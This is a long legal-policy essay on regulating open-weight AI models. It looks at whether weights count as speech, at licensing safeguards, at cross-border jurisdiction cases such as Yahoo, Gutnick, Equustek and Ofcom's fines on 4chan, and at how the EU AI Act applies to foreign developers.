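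The files are still available, which counts against the rule. Defense Distributed says its postings in 2012–2013 and 2018 led to millions of downloads. In 2020 a designer living in Germany published plans for the FGC-9, a largely printable semi-automatic carbine, which rebels in Myanmar later built. Supporters can reply that the rule has made the best-known American publisher turn foreigners away, and that not everyone who wants a gun will look for another copy. A rule on model weights would face the same difficulty, because Chinese developers also publish strong models.

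A ban on publishing an American model is harder to defend in court if a foreign model with the same abilities is free to download. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit said the government would have to show that its restriction would reduce the harm in a direct and material way. The Second Circuit was less demanding in *Corley*, so a developer's chances might depend on where it sues.

### Are weights speech?

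A person who opens a file of model weights sees billions of numbers and can't read them the way a cryptographer reads source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argues on this basis that weights are mainly machine-readable instructions, so there is no general right to distribute them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

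The simplest reply is that weights contain information, since a model can recite a poem or explain a disease because training left something about them in the numbers. An article on Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are models of "pure speech" and that restrictions should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. The article accepts that lawmakers can still regulate AI systems if they are careful about what they regulate.

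But information alone may not be enough. The Third Circuit compared code to aeronautical charts, which contain plenty of information, but courts treat them more like a compass than a book because pilots use them as tools. Weights seem more like a chart than a book. Still, some researchers study how models represent ideas and publish altered weights so that others can check their results. That use looks much like Bernstein's, and a researcher who challenged a ban on those grounds would have a better case than a company that released a chatbot.

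People also disagree about whose speech a model's answers would be. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that they are nobody's, since neither the developer nor the user has thought of or agreed with what the model will write. He still thinks that laws restricting tools for speaking deserve some review, though less strict. Another Lawfare article makes the same point using the example of ChatGPT describing the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing. Like Salib, the article does not claim that weights have no First Amendment protection at all.

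TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) instead emphasises the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to editorial control. The editorial argument applies better to a company that decides how its chatbot answers than to one that publishes weights, since users can retrain an open model to answer differently.

The right to receive information could matter a good deal for foreign models. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot probably couldn't invoke the amendment to defend an upload from Beijing. But in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the Post Office to deliver "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad. An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could rely on *Lamont*, if weights count as information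 under the First Amendment.

I would expect most courts to give weights some protection and then apply intermediate scrutiny, as the judges did in *Corley*.

 That test leaves room for a narrow rule about dangerous models and much less for a ban on everything above a certain size.

### A licence with safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections regardless. These protections would be a small burden for a government, and they would give the system a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech.

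The standard list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* recommends similar safeguards for AI licences, along with clear standards for refusing one. Applied to open weights, they might work like this:

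1. Congress defines the dangers that justify a refusal, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the tests that measure them.
2. The developer submits the weights before release, and the agency has a fixed number of days to test them.
3. If the agency misses the deadline, the developer may publish.
4. If the agency objects, it has to go to court promptly and prove the danger.

The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed on nearly all of these points, and so would a private letter like the one that shut down Fable. The Supreme Court has since held that a licensing system that applies regardless of what people say needs clear standards and court review but not the full *Freedman* procedure. A rule on model weights might qualify for these lighter requirements if it depended on a model's measured abilities and not on the opinions in its output.

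The third step is risky because a missed deadline could put a dangerous model online permanently. A longer deadline would reduce that risk but make the system look more like censorship. Judges may also struggle to assess classified evidence in a few weeks. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

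In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open weights. The digital rights group CDT (2024) warned the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor any limits on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the executive branch should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

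### The exemption for informational materials

Sanctions law has its own protection for information, which doesn't depend on whether weights are speech. In 1988 the Berman Amendment barred presidents from using the 1977 emergency powers act to block trade in books, films and other informational materials. In 1994 Congress extended the protection to material in any format or medium, and added CD-ROMs and news feeds to the examples. Weights are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive.

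The Treasury reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American could argue for a right to download K3, but not for a right to pay Moonshot to train a custom version. The exemption also excludes items under national security export controls, so it gives more protection to Americans who import weights than to those who export them.

Harvard Law Review compares the Berman Amendment's exemption to the EAR's "published" exclusion, since both protect free access to information. But the amendment limits only the emergency powers act, and the 2018 statute behind the EAR has no equivalent. BIS can therefore narrow its own exclusion, as it did for gun files, but the Treasury cannot narrow the exemption because Congress enacted it. Legion LegalTech raised the exemption in its lawsuit over Fable, even though the Commerce Department had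 relied on export law.

This leaves the president with tools poorly suited to blocking a foreign model. Export controls don't cover an American's download from a Chinese server, and the exemption limits what the president can do under the emergency powers act. Congress could pass a new law, as it did to force the sale of TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

### Outside the United States

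European courts weigh the harm from publication against the restriction on free expression, without a strong presumption against requiring a licence to publish. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to share information "regardless of frontiers", but allows restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1991, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could temporarily stop newspapers from printing a former spy's memoirs. It held that the ban became unjustified once the book was on sale in the United States, because its contents were no longer secret. A European developer could make the same argument about a model that people can already download elsewhere.

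In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send an American journal his study of how bird flu could spread between mammals. He obtained one under protest and sued. A court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper.

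British export law protects publication directly. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may restrict making information available to the public only when necessary, and no more than necessary. Whether this protection covers weights would again depend on whether they are information or a tool.

China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. A developer that objects to the October draft can lobby the Commerce Ministry, as several companies apparently did over the summer, but it cannot bring a constitutional challenge.

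## What courts decided about foreign websites

The First Amendment limits only American governments, so another country can try to apply its own law to a file posted in the United States. Anyone with an internet connection can download the file, which gives every country some reason to claim authority over it. Courts have dealt with this problem since 2000, mostly in cases about auctions, newspaper articles and videos. The leading cases do not concern model weights, but a judge deciding whether a country's law covers a download will probably start with them.

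We can apply each ruling to the test case, in which the developer is in country A, the host in C, the user in D and the victims in E. Suppose also that the page is in English, the files are free and the page doesn't mention a particular market.

### Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo

In 2000 two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a union of Jewish students, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. Yahoo replied that its servers were in the United States and that it aimed its services at Americans.

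In the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez accepted that the auctions were mainly for Americans, given their language, currency and delivery terms. He still claimed jurisdiction because the display broke French law and harmed the two groups in France. Yahoo also showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it knew that it was addressing them. Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that a country's law covers any page people there can open, but the ruling is a little narrower because it also relied on the advertisements.

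Yahoo said it could not reliably tell which visitors were French, so the judge appointed three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. A website sees each visitor's IP address, a number that the visitor's access provider assigns. A French trade association reported that about 79% of its members' connections used addresses identifiable as French, and a survey found that its members served 87% of home users. Multiplying these figures gives the experts' estimate that roughly 70% of French users could be identified by their addresses. Many of the exceptions used international providers such as AOL, whose addresses made French customers appear to be in Virginia.

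Laurie and Wallon suggested asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which they thought would bring the success rate close to 90%. Cerf objected that people could lie and that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy. The judge sided with Laurie and Wallon, and pointed out that Yahoo could also check where buyers wanted their purchases delivered. He gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay after that.

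Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable. While the case was pending, it banned items associated with hate groups from its auctions, saying the French orders had nothing to do with the change. The trial judge ruled for Yahoo in 2001 on First Amendment grounds, but the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006) reversed that decision and dismissed the case. Of the eleven judges, three thought the court had no authority over the French groups, and three others thought the dispute was not ready for a ruling, partly because the groups had not tried to collect the penalties. These six formed a majority for dismissal, so the appeals court never decided whether the French orders could bind an American company.

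The Paris court's reasoning gives D only a modest claim over the developer in the example. The developer runs no local advertisements, usually sees little more than a download count, and has no delivery address to check for a free file. D could ban offering certain models to people there, just as France had banned displaying Nazi objects, and then argue that the page breaks the ban.

### An article about a Melbourne businessman

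The strongest support for the accessibility rule comes from Australia. In October 2000 *Barron's*, an American magazine owned by Dow Jones, published an article that Joseph Gutnick, a businessman in Melbourne, considered defamatory. The article was on servers in New Jersey. The magazine's website had about 550,000 subscribers, of whom roughly 1,700 had paid with Australian credit cards. Gutnick sued in his home state of Victoria.

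In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected Dow Jones's argument that it had published an article in New Jersey, where it loaded the text onto its servers. Dow Jones had warned that any other rule would force publishers to think about the law of every country. The court reasoned that defamation does its damage when somebody reads the words, and readers in Victoria could read them only after downloading them there.

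The judges gave two practical reasons for thinking Dow Jones's fear was exaggerated. People sue where they have a reputation to protect, so a publisher can usually work out which country's law matters by asking whom the article is about. Claimants also rarely sue unless the judgment will be worth something, which often depends on where the defendant has assets. Dow Jones settled the case in 2004.

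*Gutnick* is a poor guide for model weights. A reader can understand an article as soon as they download it, but weights do no harm until someone runs the model and uses the result. If the place of harm decides which country's law applies, the ruling supports applying the law of E, where the victims are, and D has much less reason to apply its own. The first practical limit also disappears, because a model is not about a particular person, so its developer can't look up that person's home town and hire a lawyer there.

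### Signs that a seller wants foreign customers

European judges have more often asked whether a seller directed its activity at a country, a test known as targeting. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Peter Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter GmbH & Co KG* (2010), decided together with a dispute between an Austrian hotel and a German guest. Pammer, an Austrian, had booked a voyage on a German freighter through a website. He refused to board because the ship did not match its description, and he wanted his money back. The hotel guest, Oliver Heller, had left without paying. The Court had to decide whether each business had directed its activity to the customer's country, which would entitle the customer to special rules on where consumers can sue and be sued.

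The Court required evidence, before any contract, that the trader was "minded to conclude a contract" with consumers in the customer's country. The customer's ability to open the website was not enough. *ECJ determines when consumer regulation applies to online services*, a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, summarises part of the Court's list of possible signs of this intention. An email address doesn't count, and neither does the ordinary language or currency of the trader's own country.

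| Possible sign of targeting | The weights page in the example |
|---|---|
| A language or currency foreign to the trader | The page has no price. English suggests foreign readers if the developer is in Beijing, but not if it is in Texas |
| A telephone number with an international code | Usually absent |
| A foreign or neutral web domain | The host chose it. Hugging Face's address ends in ".co", which is Colombia's code |
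| Paying a search engine to reach people abroad | Unlikely for a free file |
| Mentioning customers from other countries | Possible in the launch announcement |
| An international business | Yes, but this points to no country in particular |

On this evidence, D would struggle to show that the developer had targeted it. The Court's list is not exhaustive, so a lawyer for D could look for signs of targeting that fit models better, such as the languages a model supports. Alibaba advertised its Qwen3 models as handling 119 languages and dialects. If supporting a language counted as targeting the countries where it is spoken, Alibaba would have targeted most of the world.

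A developer can also make its intentions clearer by excluding a country. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, withholds rights from people and companies based in the European Union. That is good evidence that Meta was not seeking European users, although a European can still get the files from someone else's page.

The Court of Justice applied the targeting test to trade marks in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011). L'Oréal had sued over goods on eBay's British site, including some it had intended for sale in America. The Court held that EU trade mark law covers an offer of goods stored outside Europe if the offer targets consumers in the EU. It repeated that access to the page from the EU is not enough, and it gave particular weight to where the seller is willing to deliver.

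A download has no delivery area because the host sends the file to anyone who requests it. Lawyers could therefore argue either that the developer delivers to every country or that it has chosen none. If a court accepted the first argument, targeting a country would mean almost the same as being accessible there.

European law is not consistent about this either. In *Hejduk* (2015), the same Court let an Austrian photographer sue in Austria over pictures on a German website that wasn't aimed at Austrians, but the Austrian court could award damages only for harm in Austria. So in copyright cases, being able to access a website in a country can be enough for that country's courts to hear the claim, but the claimant may not recover much.

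In March 2026 a California federal court applied the American test of contacts and found that a streaming service based in Wales had not directed its activity at the United States. According to Bloomberg Law's *Dish Fails to Establish US Ties to UK Streamer's Alleged Piracy* (2026), the evidence showed only that two Americans had subscribed briefly, with no other meaningful ties. A foreign developer that gives away weights may have no American subscribers, but thousands of American downloads would be a stronger link than two brief subscriptions.

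The EU's AI Act uses a test of its own, which asks whether a developer has placed a model on the Union market.

### Blocking at home or removing everywhere

A court with authority over the developer or host has to decide whether to order the page blocked in its own country or removed for everyone. The Supreme Court of Canada chose the wider order in *Google v Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, had accused a former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages.

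In Google v. Equustek (2017), seven of the nine judges on the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove Datalink's sites from its search results worldwide. The majority reasoned that removing them only from Canadian results would not prevent the harm, because most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada. It also thought most countries would object to selling stolen designs, and said Google could ask for the order to be changed if it forced the company to break another country's law.

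Google then went to court in California, where Equustek did not appear. A federal judge blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States in November 2017 and made the ruling permanent in December. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. The ruling allowed Google to list Datalink's pages but did not require it to. In 2018 a judge in British Columbia refused to change the original order because Google could obey it without breaking American law. An American model host could likewise obey a foreign court's order to delete a model, because American law does not normally require a host to carry one.

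The French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 in 2016 for refusing to apply the "right to be forgotten" to its search results worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all member states and, if necessary, to discourage people in Europe from using other versions. EU law did not require worldwide removal, but national regulators and courts could still order it after weighing privacy against access to information.

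Nine days later the Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, about a post insulting an Austrian politician. It held that the EU's e-commerce rules did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove the post worldwide, provided the order respected international law. It did not explain what international law would allow.

An Australian judge was more cautious in 2024. After someone stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts that showed the attack. X blocked the posts in Australia, but the Commissioner wanted them removed worldwide because Australians could still see them through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

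The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps". Justice Geoffrey Kennett did not think worldwide removal was a reasonable step, because Australia would then be deciding what people in every other country could see. He refused to extend a temporary injunction in May 2024, and the Commissioner dropped the case in June.

A local order is much less useful for weights than it was for the video in Australia. If X hides a video from Australians, most of them will not see it. If Hugging Face hides a model from people in E, a fraudster in D can still download it and use it to write to E's residents. E therefore has a better practical reason than Australia did to ask for worldwide removal.

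But Kennett's objection is also stronger, because E would be taking a tool away from researchers and companies in countries that allow it. *Equustek* suggests that a court should be more willing to make such an order when nearly every country condemns the material. A model fine-tuned to produce sexual images of children would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model that can also help write a scam would not.

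### What a deleted page leaves behind

Model weights are most like other web content when they are first released. The developer or host can delete the download page, and the host can see each visitor's IP address, as Yahoo could. A court that acts before publication or within hours of it can keep many people from getting a copy.

Courts have slightly more time to act on the largest models because they take longer to download. At 100 megabits per second, a 140-gigabyte model takes about three hours, and a 1.4-terabyte copy of Kimi K3 takes about 31 hours. A company with a connection a hundred times faster can download K3 in under 20 minutes.

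Deleting the page later does much less, because people may already have saved the model. People also save videos and articles, but a saved video has to go back online to reach another large audience, and a regulator can then try to have the new post removed. Someone with a saved model can run it in private and send thousands of messages without publishing the weights again. The regulator sees at most the messages, and may not be able to tell which model wrote them.

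Files for printing guns are a closer comparison to model weights than auctions or libel, because both do harm only after a user makes something with them. The user's decision also weakens the case against the original publisher. Yahoo's page broke French law as soon as it appeared on a French screen, while the developer in the example can reply that the user in D removed the safeguards and committed the fraud. The strength of that reply would depend on how easy the safeguards were to remove and whether the developer knew this.

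### Collecting a judgment in the United States

A claimant who wins under a broad rule still has to collect, and American law makes that difficult in defamation cases. In 2005 a Saudi businessman won a libel judgment in London against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author, although buyers in England had ordered only 23 copies of her book online. Congress responded in 2010 with the SPEECH Act, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. The act covers only defamation, so it would not apply to an award for fraud.

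Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has fined the American message board 4chan, with limited effect. The Online Safety Act covers a foreign service that has "links" with the UK. Ofcom says a service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, if the UK is a target market, or if people in the UK can access it and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act* reports that 7% of 4chan's users were in the UK, by the site's own figures, and that Ofcom relied on this to find the number significant.

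The third alternative comes close to requiring only that a website be accessible in the country. If a country wrote the same test into a law on open weights, the law could cover any dangerous model that people there can download, including the one in the example.

Ofcom asked 4chan in April 2025 for its assessment of the risks from illegal content, received no reply, and fined it £20,000 that October. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records three more fines on March 19, 2026: £450,000 for having no effective age checks on pornography, £50,000 over the missing risk assessment, and £20,000 over its terms of service. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster when Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000 total in July.

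4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. On September 15, 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. He wrote that the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). They could raise their First Amendment arguments if Ofcom came to the United States to collect.

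The judge also indicated what might happen then, in remarks that do not bind other courts. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes them at length. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, so his headline is partisan. But Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on October 20 that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the fines.

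*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political website Guido Fawkes, which reported that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the act by then. Four of the sites had blocked UK visitors, and three were still running unchanged. The four blocks count as a partial success for Ofcom, since the act is meant to protect people in the UK. A developer that blocked UK downloads of its weights would still leave the UK exposed to anyone who had downloaded them elsewhere.

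Ofcom can also ask a British court to make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers stop dealing with a site, which avoids American courts. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would remove foreign regulators' immunity so that companies like 4chan could sue them.

An American developer of open weights could rely on the rule against foreign penalties even if courts decided that weights are not speech, because the rule protects companies from foreign fines regardless of the conduct being punished.

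Fraud victims in E might do better with a private lawsuit. Most American states have a statute that lets their courts enforce foreign awards of damages, but not fines. A judge will refuse, however, if the foreign court lacked proper authority over the defendant, which American judges usually decide by American standards. An award against a developer that had sold subscriptions in E would have a fair chance of being enforced. If E's court had claimed authority only because people there could open an English-language page with a free file on it, the victims would probably not get paid.

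## Placing a model on the European market

Under the targeting test, a European court would have trouble claiming authority over the developer in the example. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, depends instead on whether someone has supplied the model on the Union market. European product law has worked this way for decades, so a company that sells kettles in Spain has to meet EU safety rules wherever its factory is. Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* compares the act's rule on foreign providers to these older product rules. The act also covers AI systems whose outputs are used in the EU, but that provision leaves out general-purpose models.

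### How a free download becomes supply

Article 2(1)(a) applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, including companies based elsewhere. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that many operations, so the rule covers nearly every well-known open-weight language model.

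Three definitions in Article 3 settle who owes the duties:

- A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.
- Placing on the market means making the model available on the Union market for the first time.
- Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

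A developer can't avoid the AI Act by charging nothing. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, whether a supply is commercial depends on its business context, how regular it is and what the supplier intends. Moonshot gives away Kimi K3's weights but sells access to its models, so its upload is almost certainly commercial. A student who posts one fine-tuned model for fun is probably not acting commercially. A non-profit laboratory that releases models regularly is harder to classify, because non-profits can also act commercially under the Blue Guide.

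The AI Act's structure supports a broad reading, because Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from some duties. That exemption would be nearly pointless if free uploads were never commercial. A developer could argue for a narrower reading by citing the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in the same year. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, excludes open-source software from commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it. The AI Act has no such recital for general-purpose models.

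Recital 97 of the AI Act lists libraries and direct downloads among the ways to place a model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, add uploading a model to a public hub. In that case the provider is the developer, not the hub. If several organisations train a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them, which for INTELLECT-1 would be Prime Intellect.

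The guidelines don't explain when a page accessible worldwide offers a download "on the Union market". They refer readers to the Blue Guide, which applies something like the targeting test to online sales. Under that test, the act might not apply to the developer in the example. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), from the law firm Clifford Chance, finds the Commission's examples useful but "not in themselves sufficient". The guidelines also aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, and it has not yet had to decide whether a worldwide upload counts as placing a model on the EU market.

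### What an open developer owes

The act partly exempts open-source developers unless their model has "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable models.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
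| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an authorised representative, if based outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence requires extra permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta doesn't qualify. A developer may still forbid seriously dangerous uses and sell optional support or premium features.

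The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Kimi K3, a much larger model, is probably above it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is as capable as the leading models. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than its size suggests, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. That is sensible for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

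Article 55 sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, and the Commission expects the developer to fulfil them for as long as the model is in use. The developer of an open model cannot see that use, but it can read incident reports and test popular modified versions. The duty to keep the model secure mostly concerns the period before the upload, because anyone can download the weights afterward. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the act, therefore lets signatories stop protecting weights once they are public.

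Article 54 requires a foreign developer to appoint its representative before it places the model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the act, the representative has to resign and tell the AI Office why. Regulators therefore have a contact in Europe, but they may not be able to collect fines there, because the fines fall on the developer. A developer that intends to ignore the act can also decline to appoint a representative.

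Under Article 53(1)(c), the copyright policy has to identify and respect opt-outs, by which European authors and publishers can forbid commercial text and data mining of their work. Recital 106, which João Pedro Quintais criticised as described earlier, adds that this applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by following looser rules elsewhere. The policy is a condition of supplying the model in Europe, and the Commission enforces it, not the copyright owner. Copying in Japan still doesn't infringe European copyright. A recital also can't create a duty that the articles don't contain, so a developer could still contest whether the requirement covers training outside Europe.

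### When the licence leaves Europe out

Some developers have tried to avoid EU rules by excluding Europe from their licences. The licence for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, a model from June 2025, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and forbids using the model or its outputs there. A Danish software firm could still download the model and build it into a customer-service assistant for Danish shops.

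The Commission's guidelines deal with this in three steps:

1. The model reaches the Union market when the firm puts its assistant on sale, because the model is part of the assistant.
2. Normally the original developer would then be the model's provider, even if it had first supplied the model outside the EU.
3. But if the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use on the Union market, including in other companies' products, the firm that integrated the model becomes its provider.

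Tencent's licence seems to meet the condition in step 3, so the Danish firm would owe the duties of a company that trained the model. It could do only part of the job:

| What the firm needs | Can it supply this? |
|---|---|
| Architecture, size, input and output formats | Yes, from the published files |
| Test results | Partly. It can run its own tests, but may not know how Tencent tested the model |
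| Training method, computing power and energy use | Only what Tencent has published |
| Origin and selection of the training data | Only what Tencent has published, which is unlikely to be enough |
| Policy on copyright opt-outs | Only for training the firm does itself |
| Summary of the training content | No, unless Tencent helps |

The open-source exemption wouldn't apply to the firm, because a licence that shuts out whole countries doesn't let everyone use the model. Even with the exemption, the firm would still have to provide the training summary. An honest firm therefore has little choice but to pick a different model. The rule amounts to a ban on building Hunyuan into European products. It requires nothing of Tencent, and it works reasonably well because the Danish firm has an office and a bank account in the EU.

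The rule also fills a gap. Product law usually turns to the importer when a foreign manufacturer is out of reach, but the AI Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as the assistant, not for models (European Commission, *Article 3*).

I doubt the Court of Justice would readily accept the guidelines' solution. Under Article 3, a provider is someone who develops a model or has one developed, and the Danish firm has done neither. It has also put its name only on the assistant, not on the model. The Commission would reply that otherwise nobody would be responsible for a model that Europeans use every day.

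Meta's exclusion for Llama 4 is narrower than Tencent's. It covers only the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, and it expressly lets Europeans use products that contain them. Meta's terms therefore let an American company build Llama 4 into an app and offer the app in Paris. Because Meta has excluded European licensees but not the European market, it probably remains the provider under step 2. If a French firm used Llama 4 in breach of the policy, Meta could argue that the firm should answer for the model, though the guidelines are less clear on that case.

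Most Chinese developers do not exclude anyone from using their models. Siemens has agreed to build Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, according to Zhang Ying's *The EU's "Conditional Need"* (2026). Alibaba would normally be the provider of those models and Siemens the provider of the software. This default also matters for the example, because the guidelines require a clear exclusion before responsibility passes to someone else. A developer that posts a model for the whole world and says nothing about Europe therefore becomes answerable once a company sells a product containing it there. Under the targeting test, saying nothing about Europe would have helped the developer.

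### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time. A third of that is about 930,000 hours, or roughly $1.9 million at $2 an hour, and few companies spend that much on fine-tuning. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A modifier who knew nothing about V3's training would therefore become a provider after spending about $60,000. This makes users who modify a model more likely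 to become providers when its developer publishes less about its training.

A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, and needs a copyright policy only for that data. It can therefore have less to do than the Danish firm, which changed nothing but has to account for the entire model.

The one-third threshold does not cover the user in country D. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Removing safeguards can make a model much more dangerous, which under the guidelines is a reason to treat the modifier as a provider, but it takes very little computing power. The Commission could depart from its indicator in a serious case, though its FAQ presents the one-third rule as the whole test. Several people could also modify a model in turn, each staying below the threshold,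 without any of them becoming its provider.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a company builds on the same initial large training run as one model. This could give developers more time, because models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 don't have to comply until August 2, 2027. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and a further-trained version, V3.1, in August 2025, so it can argue that V3.1 shares V3's 2027 deadline. K3 came out in July 2026 and gets no extra time unless Moonshot built it on an older training run.

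### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. By August the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

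Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code. The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can also hope for smaller fines. These benefits mean little to a company that doesn't expect the EU to collect a fine from it.

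A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by August 2026. Meta signed this one. The large Chinese model developers again did not, and Lenovo was the only Chinese signatory Zhang's article named. Zhang thinks the large developers face pressure from both Europe and Beijing, since complying in Europe could mean handing over information about models whose export Beijing wants to control.

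### Fines and the first requests

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce risks or take a model off the market. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access for testing can lead to a fine.

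Moonshot has about $300 million in annual recurring revenue, and 3% of that would be only $9 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million. Alibaba's turnover was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, which would allow a fine of around $4 billion. Alibaba has European customers and data centres, so the Commission could collect the fine. Moonshot has much less to lose in Europe, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a European fine.

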